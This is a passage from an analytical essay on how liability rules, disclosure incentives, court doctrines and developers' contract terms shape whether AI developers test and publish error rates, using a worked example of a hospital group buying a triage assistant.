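Even moderate trust can greatly reduce disclosure in the triage market. Suppose the group's estimate for a silent developer is halfway between the market average of $1.0 million and the true average among silent developers. If disclosure is free, the worst third of developers stay silent instead of almost none. If it costs $300,000, 53% stay silent instead of 30%. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that firms have less incentive to disclose voluntarily when even a small fraction of buyers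 always assume a product is very safe.

A hospital group has more at stake than a player in a laboratory experiment, and it can pay lawyers and specialists to question a supplier. But it gets little feedback that might teach it to be more suspicious. Serious errors are rare, staff may not trace them to the model, and the group never sees how the models it rejected would have performed with its patients.

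Suspicion also helps only if the buyer notices that something is missing. Grossman gives the example of a house with so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask. He suggests that disclosure laws are meant for this situation, because they require the seller to report known defects even if the buyer doesn't ask about them. Buyers of general-purpose models have the same problem. A hospital may ask about accuracy and bias but not think to ask whether the model gives different advice when a patient writes in a second language.

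### What disclosure costs

According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a disclosure cost prevents full disclosure only if, for some sellers, it exceeds what they would gain by not being taken for the worst. In the triage market, developers with losses between $1.7 million and $2.0 million would gain less than $300,000 this way, so a cost of $300,000 keeps them silent. Their silence makes the average silent developer look better than the worst, so developers with losses as low as $1.4 million also stay silent.

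Disclosing a risk may hurt an AI developer far more than paying for an audit does. Attackers can exploit a published weakness, a patient's lawyer might use it as evidence, and competitors can learn from it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can take protective measures. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose more when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

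Ding illustrates the setting with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

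In one of Ding's numerical examples, advanced laboratories that find a hazard publish a warning 18% of the time, and less advanced ones do so 28% of the time. A rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to some defenders, rivals speed up after only 8% of public warnings, and the share of hazards reported through either channel rises to 31% for advanced laboratories and 33% for the others. Ding chose these figures to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

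The model concerns rival laboratories and dangerous capabilities, so it applies only indirectly to a hospital buying a triage assistant. Still, it implies that a developer may stay silent to protect its lead rather than to hide a bad error rate, so a hospital that always assumes the worst could misjudge that developer. Developers could also tell hospitals in confidence what they would not publish. But a hospital would need this information before choosing a supplier, and the more hospitals a developer told, the harder it would be to keep the information from competitors.

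### Testing for risks that nobody has measured

A law requiring developers to disclose every risk they know about would give hospitals the bad results as well as the good ones, but developers might respond by testing less. Polinsky and Shavell examine this trade-off in a model where each firm sells a different product and does not initially know how much harm the product causes. The firm can find out by paying for a test, whose cost varies from firm to firm, and can then prove the result to buyers. Buyers know the range of possible harms but cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested. In the basic version, the firm is not liable and buyers bear the harm, much as a hospital does under deployer liability.

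When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good test results and hide bad ones, so testing benefits it more than it would if the firm had to publish every result. Compulsory disclosure also makes it safer for a firm not to test, because buyers no longer suspect a firm that publishes nothing of hiding bad results.

Both effects appear in the triage market. Suppose disclosure is free and voluntary, and half of the developers can test for less than $343,000 per customer. Testing raises the price a developer can charge by $343,000 on average, so these developers test, and the market settles at the cut-off of $1.17 million found earlier. Half of the increase comes from the option to hide bad results, and half from avoiding the suspicion that falls on developers that don't test. About 59% of those that test publish their results, so hospitals learn the error rates of 29% of all models.

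Under compulsory disclosure, hospitals assume that an untested model has the average loss of $1.0 million. A developer that tests its model gains a dollar for every dollar the loss is below that average and loses a dollar for every dollar it is above. The expected gains and losses cancel out, so no developer in this example will pay for a test, and hospitals learn nothing.

The example exaggerates the loss of testing because the hospital group buys one assistant whatever the result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm with a good result can sell to more buyers, so some firms still test when disclosure is compulsory. They find that either rule can be better for society overall, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more. They could not find a simple condition for when one effect outweighs the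 other.

Two assumptions in Polinsky and Shavell's economic model make compulsory disclosure look worse than it might be for AI. First, firms use test results to inform buyers and set prices, but cannot use them to make the product safer. An AI developer can retrain a system after finding a fault, which gives it another reason to test. Second, no rules require firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also require them to disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate this perfectly. US rules, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A regulator choosing tests for a general-purpose AI system would have far more uses to consider.

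Whether these results hold depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, buyers still bear the harm that careful firms cause, so the same trade-off arises. Under strict liability, buyers receive full compensation, so they have no financial reason to care about the risk. Voluntary and compulsory disclosure then have the same effect, and firms test mainly to learn how much to add to their prices to cover damages.

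Strict liability can also give a firm a reason to disclose bad news if buyers can take precautions. A developer that pays for triage errors would want hospitals to know which patients the model misclassifies, so nurses could check those cases first. Polinsky and Shavell add that careless buyers must lose their compensation, since otherwise they would have little reason to act on the warning. Under deployer liability, the hospital already has that reason, but a developer with a bad result may prefer not to disclose it.

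## How a disclosed risk changes legal responsibility

When a developer writes down a bad test result, it loses bargaining power over the price and creates a document that lawyers can use. Suppose the triage developer tests its model separately on adults and children and adds this sentence to its safety documentation: "Advice was seriously wrong in 12 of every 10,000 consultations about children and 2 of every 10,000 about adults." If the assistant later misjudges a seriously ill child, that sentence could affect the lawsuit in three ways.

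The family's lawyer could use the disclosure to prove that the developer knew of the danger. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible as evidence of what a company knew or could foresee. The developer could use the same disclosure to prove that it warned the hospital. Both the family and the developer could also use it as evidence against the hospital, which knew that the assistant failed children six times as often as adults and let it advise children without extra checks.

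OpenAI has already cited its published safety scorecard in court. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged his suicide. OpenAI responded that the model had passed tests on users' mental health and pointed to the scorecard, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

The effect on professional users is clearest for lawyers who file court papers with citations that a language model invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains the technical cause of these inventions and argues that lawyers can therefore no longer call them an unimaginable surprise. The lawyer who signs the filing remains responsible for it. A hospital whose staff had read the children's figure would have even less excuse, because they would know how often the assistant fails and with whom.

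How a court would treat an AI developer in such a case is still uncertain. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, there is little case law on injuries from medical AI and no clear framework for claims against developers. The closest rules come from cases about asbestos, drugs and surgical robots.

### What a supplier must warn about

The duty to warn is a supplier's legal duty to tell buyers or users about dangers it knows or should know of. The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) sets out the duty and most of its exceptions. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville made the pipe, which carried no warning, and Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to Johns-Manville.

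A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn Johns-Manville, which had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s. The trial judge set aside the verdict against Special Electric, but the Supreme Court held that the evidence supported it.

In California, as in most US states, a supplier must warn about a risk that it knew of or could have learned of from the medical and scientific knowledge available. Every firm in the supply chain has this duty. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that a prudent supplier would have warned. In a strict liability claim, it is enough to show that a warning was feasible and that its absence caused the injury. But both claims require that the risk was knowable, so failure to warn is the part of strict liability that most resembles negligence.

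### Warning the buyer instead of the patient

A developer rarely deals with patients, and several doctrines allow a supplier in that position to warn a professional instead. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of drugs or medical devices can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risk. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) for the classic form of the rule. *Reyes* also illustrates a limit of the rule. A baby developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. Because no doctor had considered her individual case, the court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached her parents.

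Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the doctrine may still protect a developer whose software advises a doctor, but not one whose chatbot advises patients with no clinician in between. The triage developer therefore has a better defence if a nurse sees the advice first than if the patient gets it directly.

Even with a nurse or doctor involved, the learned intermediary doctrine fits AI poorly because it assumes that the clinician can judge the product's risks. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* points out that when a language model produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect the fault. *Beyond Automation* finds the comparison with drugs strained when clinicians cannot verify how a system behaves. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects courts' reliance on physicians' expertise to leave more injured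 patients without compensation. A measured error rate would partly answer this objection because it could prompt a nurse to check every answer about a child, even if the nurse can't tell why a particular answer is wrong.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) is the closest parallel to the triage example. Intuitive had sold a surgical robot to Harrison Medical Center. It advised surgeons not to use the robot to remove the prostates of obese patients, setting the limit at a body mass index of 30, or of patients who had already had lower abdominal surgery. It also told them to tilt the patient steeply head down. Scott Bildsten performed his first unsupervised robotic prostate removal on Fred Taylor, who had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not use the steep tilt. Taylor suffered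 a torn rectum and lasting injuries, and died about four years later.

The surgeon, Bildsten, and the hospital, Harrison, settled before trial. The jury found that Intuitive, which made the surgical robot, had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. Harrison decided which surgeons could use the robot and had required only two supervised operations. It needed to know the risks to decide whether two were enough. According to *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital*, strict liability governs whether the warnings to the hospital were adequate.

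The same reasoning would require the triage developer to warn the hospital group, which decides which patients use the assistant. But the Washington court was interpreting a state product liability statute, and whether such laws cover AI software is unresolved. Etkin and Joralemon report that a US federal court held in 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for claims about defective design. The parties settled before any appeal.

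Under the sophisticated user defence, a supplier also need not warn professionals about dangers that their profession already knows. California adopted this defence in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), ruling against a certified air-conditioning technician who sued a manufacturer for not warning him about the danger of a common refrigerant. His own knowledge did not matter, because someone with his training should have known the danger. Hospitals know that language models make mistakes, but they cannot know that a particular model errs six times as often with children unless someone measures it and tells them, so the defence would not cover that risk.

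An expert buyer's knowledge doesn't necessarily protect the people who use the product next. In Webb's case the California Supreme Court therefore adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. Under this doctrine, the supplier must prove that it warned the buyer adequately, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Whether its reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned the users itself.

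The court observed that a manufacturer might not disclose a dangerous component if a warning would make its own product less attractive. An application vendor selling a triage product would have the same reason not to disclose a risk to children. A developer might also be able to warn the final user more easily than an asbestos broker could, for example by training the model to add a warning whenever someone asks about a child.

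A developer that sells through a vendor could argue instead that it supplied only a component. Under the component parts doctrine, which California applied in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the maker of a part is liable for injuries from the finished product only if the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the maker helped build the part into the product and thereby made the product defective. The doctrine limits liability because a parts maker cannot monitor every product that contains its parts. A developer could make this argument if a vendor decided on its own to put a general-purpose model to medical use. The argument is weaker if the errors come from the model itself, or if the developer's engineers helped adapt it for triage.

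### Four choices about a test on children

Suppose 20,000 of the group's 100,000 consultations each year are about children. At the rates the developer measured, the assistant's errors injure 24 children and 16 adults. The total is still 40 patients and $2.0 million, but the children account for $1.2 million of it.

The group can use this information. Set aside the nurses' review in the earlier table, and suppose that a nurse can check a consultation for $15 and will catch half of the serious errors in time. A check is worth its cost if

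error rate × ½ × $50,000 > $15,

which means an error rate above 6 in 10,000. Checking every child's consultation costs $300,000 and prevents 12 injuries, saving $600,000. Checking the adults as well would cost another $1.2 million and save only $400,000. A group that knew only the overall rate of 4 in 10,000 would check nobody.

The developer can skip testing the model on children, test it and stay silent, give a vague warning, or publish the rate. The table shows the likely results of each choice in a US state that divides damages by fault.

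| Developer's choice | Evidence against the developer | Who probably bears the children's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | No record that it knew | Mostly the hospital group |
| Tests and stays silent | An internal report of the risk | Mostly the developer if the report comes out, otherwise mostly the group |
| Gives a vague warning | The warning, and the report if it comes out | Mostly the group, with a share for the developer if a court finds the warning inadequate |
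| Gives the measured rate | The published figure | The group, though checks can halve the losses |

If the developer has not tested the model on children, the family must prove that a careful developer would have done so and that the results would have prevented the injury. The hospital is easier to sue because it dealt with the child directly. To recover some of its payment from the developer, the hospital would have to prove the same two points.

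If the developer found the risk in testing and did not disclose it, its test report would probably be the family's best evidence. The hospital could argue that it had no way to discover the risk. The family might also win punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. Ramakrishnan cites the usual standard, which allows them for reckless indifference to the rights of others.

A vague warning might read "Performance may vary across patient groups, including children." The developer would argue that this put the hospital on notice and that the hospital could have asked for details. The hospital would answer that it could not tell from the warning whether the error rate was high enough to justify paying nurses to check. The California Supreme Court offers the hospital some support, since it requires an adequate warning about the particular hazard. If the jury then saw the developer's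 report, it would learn that the developer knew the exact error rate when it wrote the warning.

A hospital that knows the measured rate and adds no checks is in much the same position as Taylor's surgeon, who operated against specific written advice. A urologist testifying for Intuitive told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent. Publishing the rate does not fully protect the developer, because California law treats a defective design as a separate wrong from a missing warning. The family could cite the rate as proof that the model was unfit for children.

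### What developers have reason to publish

Publishing the children's rate would also reduce the developer's price. In the market described earlier, a hospital group with no information about a model expects the average loss of $1.0 million. The published rates would raise that expected loss to $2.0 million. Checking the children would then save the group a net $300,000, bringing its expected cost down to $1.7 million. The group would therefore pay the developer $700,000 a year less.

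A vague warning would hardly affect the price, especially if every competitor issued a similar one, and would give the developer at least an arguable defence. Forbidding a use could provide a stronger defence. If the developer's documentation excludes patients under 18, a hospital that lets the assistant advise children has ignored an explicit limit, and the developer has revealed no error rate. Intuitive gave this kind of advice when it told surgeons which patients to avoid. A triage developer paid per consultation might still hesitate to exclude children, because it would lose a fifth of its business if hospitals complied.

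Deployer liability should therefore lead developers to publish long lists of limitations and forbidden uses but few measured failure rates. Each listed limitation helps the developer argue that the hospital was at fault, while each bad failure rate lowers the price the developer can charge. Developers with unusually good results are the exception, because they gain by publishing them.

Some pressures work against this pattern. Courts may reject warnings that are too general, and a large hospital group can refuse to buy from a developer that provides no figures. In *Johnson*, the California court worried that warnings about well-known dangers lead people to ignore all warnings, so a very long list could fail to inform anyone.

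Finding such documents would not prove that liability had produced them, because the developer may not have measured medical errors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most documentation frameworks are poorly adapted to particular fields, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Why liability may discourage testing

Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The argument has six premises:

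1. A company that looks for dangers in its product may find some, and this can damage its reputation and sales. Companies would therefore have reasons to avoid testing even if nobody could sue them.
2. Lawsuits strengthen those reasons. Test results can help an injured person prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation.
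3. Testing also helps a company show that it took reasonable care, but the same records give the other side's lawyers more to attack.
4. In other dangerous industries, regulators can demand tests, disclosure and recalls. AI developers face no comparable regime, so a self-interested developer has less reason to test than a carmaker does.
5. It would be unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.
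6. Society depends on these companies to discover the risks of advanced AI because they employ most of the leading experts, and some of the gravest risks are still poorly understood.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and proposes a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent parties checking the work before anyone is harmed.

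Most of Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, so this argument does not oppose liability itself. Ramakrishnan also does not think strict liability would solve the problem, because evidence of wrongdoing would still increase damages, and evidence that a model caused harm would become even more costly to the developer. For example, a developer might choose between publishing a model's weights and selling access through an API, which can record how people use the model. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to trace the attack to a published model, so the need to prove causation favours publishing the weights, the riskier option. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, the developer must also consider that a court might find the release careless.

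The premises about incentives are plausible, but they rest on legal scholarship about toxic substances and other dangerous products, not on measurements of what AI companies do. OpenAI's use of its scorecard shows that testing can be valuable in court, and most of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish safety results. These developers may still avoid measuring or publishing the failure rates that would help an injured patient most. The fourth premise is also weaker than it was. Ramakrishnan's own footnotes cite California and New York laws that require advanced AI developers to adopt safety protocols, although these laws concern catastrophic harm, not hospital triage errors.

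If patients could sue only the hospital that deployed the model, the developer's test results could not increase the damages it owed, so it would have no legal reason to avoid testing. It would still have a commercial reason, because a bad result could cost it $700,000 per customer. In practice, patients and hospitals may try to hold the developer liable for failing to warn, and evidence that it knew of the risk would help them. A developer that usually escapes liability may therefore avoid tests that could produce such evidence.

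### Making ignorance and silence costly

One reply is that ignorance offers little protection if courts also hold developers liable for what they should have known. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, for the principle that a seller is responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Under that principle, the triage developer could be liable for errors in triaging children whether or not it tested for them.

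The family would still have to prove what the missing test would have shown. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirements for proving causation when requiring strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, many courts presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning. Winston's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* reports that in 2024 California's Supreme Court recognised a new way to prove causation in failure-to-warn cases against makers of prescription drugs and medical devices.

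Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour if the model had clearly malfunctioned, as when it encourages a user to commit suicide. Carelessness is harder to infer from a triage error, because a single misjudged fever may look like a mistake that a good nurse could have made. The developer's fault lies in a pattern of 12 errors in 10,000, which nobody can see in one child's case.

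Courts could also punish wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. A developer that saw early signs of trouble with children and cancelled the test might owe punitive damages for consciously disregarding the risk. A developer whose staff had never thought about children wouldn't owe these damages. Other developers might also respond to the threat of damages by keeping fewer records of their suspicions.

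Penalties for concealment would address silence more directly, but they would have to be large. The triage developer keeps $700,000 a year from each hospital group by hiding the children's rate. If the report has a one in four chance of coming out, and the developer pays nothing otherwise, hiding the rate remains profitable unless the award exceeds $2.8 million. Compensating all the injured children would cost $1.2 million, so the penalty would have to add more than $1.6 million.

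If a penalty applied only to hidden results, developers would be safer not testing, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell found with compulsory disclosure. Ramakrishnan proposes measures to avoid this. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. They could also impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired competent independent experts to investigate such risks periodically. After certain catastrophes, executives of a company that had hired no such experts would be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would be enough, particularly for harms large enough to bankrupt the developer.

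### Protecting those who disclose

The law could also make disclosure less dangerous for the developer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants suggested safe harbors to protect developers, outside evaluators and government bodies that disclose a risk scenario before anyone has found a way to reduce the risk. A safe harbor protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Without such protection, participants warned, people may have strong reasons to suppress the information.

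The paper recommends safe harbors for reports made in good faith. It also records support for sharing general findings widely while giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. The workshop focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI, so its recommendations may not suit ordinary medical errors. Publishing details of a possible cyberattack could help an attacker, but a hospital needs details of the error rate for children to protect its patients.

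A narrow safe harbor might stop lawyers from using the triage developer's published error rate to prove that it knew of the risk. The family could still sue over a carelessly designed model, but it would lose some useful evidence. Bills that offer immunity in return for disclosure would go further and could give developers less reason to fix their models. Neither protection would make up for the $700,000 a year that the developer loses from each customer by publishing the rate.

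## Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Most customers buy on the developer's standard terms, and a few clauses in those terms determine how much a hospital can recover after compensating a patient.

A warranty is a promise about the product. A disclaimer withdraws promises that the law would otherwise imply in a sale, such as a promise that the product is fit for the buyer's purpose. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, and either side can give one. Developers also forbid certain uses and limit how customers may test the product or publish the results. None of these clauses binds a patient who is not a party to the contract.

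### The developers' standard terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish the terms on which they sell to businesses. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* online in November 2026 is undated. OpenAI issued a new Services Agreement in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to such terms, a later version took effect on 1 January 2026 and kept the same liability cap. OpenAI's more detailed rules are in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. Google Cloud last changed its similar service-specific terms in July 2026. SaaSGuard (2026), an automated contract checker, quotes the liability cap in Google Cloud's general terms, and ConductAtlas summarises what those terms require customers to cover.

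| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation, with no promise of accuracy | None | Outputs may be inaccurate |
| Cap on what it owes a customer | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees |
| Claims it covers for customers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
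| Claims customers cover for it | Those about their applications and content, or breaches of the agreement | Those about their inputs and data, or breaches of the usage rules | Those about their data and applications |
| Medical use | "Not intended" for diagnosis or treatment | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its use | Clinical use forbidden |
| Testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering | Customer may run benchmarks, but may not let a third party run them |

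Of the three, only OpenAI promises anything about how well its AI service works, and this promise gives it a reason to leave error rates out of its documentation. If the documentation gave a triage error rate of 4 in 10,000 and the hospital group measured 8 in 10,000, the group could claim a breach of warranty, which it could not do if the documentation gave no rate. A customer might argue that a published safety report counts as documentation, since OpenAI's previous business terms included any documentation it made publicly available. The effect is probably small, because the cap limits damages for breach and OpenAI separately disclaims accuracy.

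The triage assistant would break two of Google's terms, which forbid customers to use its generative AI for clinical purposes or in an online service that people under 18 are likely to use. OpenAI's position is less clear. It states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the same document sets conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must verify its answers and use their own professional judgment. A hospital can learn from such clauses who will bear the loss if it goes ahead, but not how often the model makes mistakes.

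OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also lets OpenAI update the service. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI will notify the customer, which then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. The hospital group would need nearly three months to detect that an update had doubled its triage errors.

Google's limits on testing could matter more to a hospital than to a software company. A customer may publish benchmark results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the tests and lets Google test the customer's own public products in return. A hospital that tested a model on patients' records could not publish the records, so it could not publish the results. It may also lack the staff to test without outside help. Google Cloud lists a December 2025 clarification of customers' testing rights. The testing clause concerns tests of Google's services, so a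 hospital might argue that it does not cover an outside audit of the hospital's own triage product.

### What has changed since 2023

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, some argued that the law needed to regulate only the firms at the end of the supply chain. They reasoned that these firms would buy models only from developers that gave them enough information and guarantees, which would put pressure on developers to provide both. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, tested this argument in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI.

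All five companies sold their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. Four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the customer had paid. (The institute writes that all five did, but its table shows no such limit for Meta.) Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required businesses using its API to cover it against essentially any claim related to that use, even if they had followed its rules.

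A weakness of the review is that it examined OpenAI's general Terms of Use, although OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) had governed the API since August of that year.

Anthropic has since given customers better terms. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes the company's announcement that it would defend API customers against copyright claims from 1 January 2024, and customers now indemnify Anthropic only for the narrower set of claims in the table. OpenAI's terms became worse for customers in May 2025. Customers had previously indemnified OpenAI for claims about their inputs, and the new agreement replaced "Input" with "Customer Content", a term that included outputs in the earlier version. But a customer that suffers a loss because of a wrong answer is in much the same position as in 2023.

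Contract terms alone can't refute the argument that deployers' liability puts pressure on developers. A developer can publish test results without guaranteeing them, and a hospital can use those results to choose a model. But the hospital has little contractual protection if the results are wrong.

### What a liability cap does to the developer's incentive

Suppose the hospital group pays the developer $300,000 a year in fees, and the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. Without the cap, the developer would have to reimburse the full $2.0 million the group pays to patients. The cap leaves the group to bear $1.7 million of that loss, or 85%.

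If the developer now spends $600,000 to halve the errors, the loss falls to $1.0 million. The developer still pays $300,000, because both totals exceed the cap, and the group receives the whole benefit. The developer would save nothing in damages until it had cut the errors by more than 85%. A higher cap changes this only slowly:

| Cap | Developer pays at present | Developer pays if errors halve | Saving |
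|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $0 |
| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $500,000 |
| None | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

The cap would have to exceed $1.6 million, more than five times the yearly fees, for damages alone to make the $600,000 of work worthwhile. The group could still pay the developer extra for a safer model, but only if it could see the improvement.

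OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps protect new customers least, because they are based on the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A hospital group that had paid for one month could recover at most $25,000, half the compensation for one patient. Both companies also exclude indirect and consequential losses. A developer might argue that money paid to patients is a loss of this kind, and that it therefore owes the group nothing.

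A cap does not necessarily discourage disclosure. The hospital group bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to ask about error rates, and the developer risks little in contract damages by answering honestly. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct gives the developer some further reason to disclose. If the developer had measured the high error rate for children and kept quiet, and the group could show that this was wilful misconduct, the developer might owe the children's full $1.2 million instead of $300,000. Like other penalties for concealment, however, the exception favours developers that never test. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits.

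### When the customer must cover the developer

The indemnities that customers give can cancel the effect of a law that makes developers liable. Suppose the hospital group built its triage assistant on OpenAI's API, and a court orders OpenAI to pay 70% of patients' $2.0 million in losses. The assistant is a customer application, and the group has promised to cover claims related to it, so OpenAI could ask the group for the $1.4 million. The liability cap doesn't apply, because OpenAI's agreement exempts indemnities from it. With its own $0.6 million share, the group would bear the whole $2.0 million, and the court's order would give OpenAI no financial reason to improve the model.

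If an application vendor built the assistant, the vendor would owe the indemnity instead. A small vendor might be unable to pay, leaving the developer with the loss. Courts in some US states also read indemnities narrowly when the company seeking reimbursement was careless. Colorado has banned some indemnities in AI contracts.

Anthropic's customers promise less, agreeing to cover claims related to their inputs and data or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A patient's complaint about bad advice does not clearly fit either description, although Anthropic could point out that the advice was a response to an input. The customer also owes nothing to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's wilful misconduct or violation of the law.

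### Copyright claims and wrong answers

The indemnities that developers give their customers cover a different risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's outputs infringe intellectual property. Anthropic and Google expressly include claims about training data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not cap this protection.

The developer might defend the hospital group and pay any damages if the triage assistant reproduced a publisher's copyrighted symptom questionnaire, but if the assistant told the parents of a child with meningitis to wait until morning, the group could recover from the developer only up to the liability cap. A business customer that reads only that its supplier "offers an indemnity" could easily miss this difference.

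The copyright protection has gaps too. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude outputs combined with technology they did not supply, an exclusion that could apply to many application vendors' products. Google covers only unmodified outputs of the services on its list. It also states that the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a customer's behalf, are not outputs, and it makes customers solely responsible for those actions. OpenAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what its agents do.

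Developers have a plausible reason for treating the two risks differently. They chose the training data, and they can use the same legal defence for thousands of customers, whereas medical errors depend partly on how each hospital uses the model. This is a fair reason not to cover every triage error, but it is less convincing for errors caused by the model itself, such as misjudging children at every hospital that uses it.

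The cost of full cover is another obstacle. If fifty hospital groups each paid $300,000 and lost $2.0 million, the developer would collect $15 million in fees and owe $100 million. It would have to charge each group another $17 per consultation to cover the losses above the cap.

### Does an indemnity signal quality or replace information?

Grossman's argument about warranties suggests that hospitals could infer how safe a model is from its developer's willingness to cover errors. Suppose one model causes $1.0 million in losses a year and another causes $2.0 million, and both developers cap their liability at $300,000. Removing the cap would cost the safer developer $700,000 a year and the other $1.7 million. A hospital group that cannot tell the models apart expects to lose $1.2 million above the cap. If it offers that amount for unlimited cover, only the safer developer gains by accepting.

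The copyright indemnities cannot distinguish developers in this way, because all three companies offer much the same one. Google Cloud tells customers that they will "automatically receive" its protection. The offer suggests that Google thinks it can afford the risk, but customers cannot use it to compare Google's training data with a competitor's.

An indemnity from the developer weakens customers' reason to ask about the training data. A customer worried about unlicensed material could demand a list of sources, but a promise to pay for any lawsuit removes much of the worry, so the indemnity substitutes for disclosure.

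With medical errors, the substitution could injure people. Having nurses check every child's consultation would cost the hospital group $300,000 and prevent $600,000 in losses. If the developer covered all losses, the group would pay for the nurses but the developer would receive the savings, so the group would have no financial reason to ask about the error rate for children or to hire the nurses. Without the checks, 12 more children a year would be injured.

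The developer could prevent this by making its cover conditional. It would have to tell the group about the children's rate, require the checks and contribute to their cost, but it would still be better off. Developers already attach such conditions to copyright cover. OpenAI withdraws its protection from API customers who disable or ignore relevant filters and safety features, and Google has a similar rule. Conditional cover can give the developer a reason to explain how its product fails.

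An unconditional indemnity is much less informative. It may indicate how large the developer expects losses to be, but it doesn't show which patients are at risk, which is what a nurse needs to know.

### Who can obtain test results

The Future of Life Institute expected small businesses to lack the power to change developers' terms. Anthropic's contract is consistent with this, because Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, while a change requested by the customer needs both parties' signatures. Large customers can negotiate their own agreements, so the public terms mainly show what customers without bargaining power get.

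OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets every customer request, once a year, the latest independent reports on OpenAI's security controls. The customer must keep the reports confidential. These audits cover the protection of the service and its data. The agreement gives customers no similar right to results on medical accuracy or bias, although the same arrangement could work for them.

Knowing the model's error rate for children would save the hospital group a net $300,000 a year, as much as it pays for the model. Twenty such groups would save $6 million a year. But if each group negotiates separately and must keep the answer confidential, the first to obtain the rate cannot share it with the others. A purchasing consortium could request the rate on behalf of all twenty and threaten to buy elsewhere. A few hospitals acting alone have less leverage, even if they write demands for information into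 their contracts, as some have done since a US federal disclosure rule ended.

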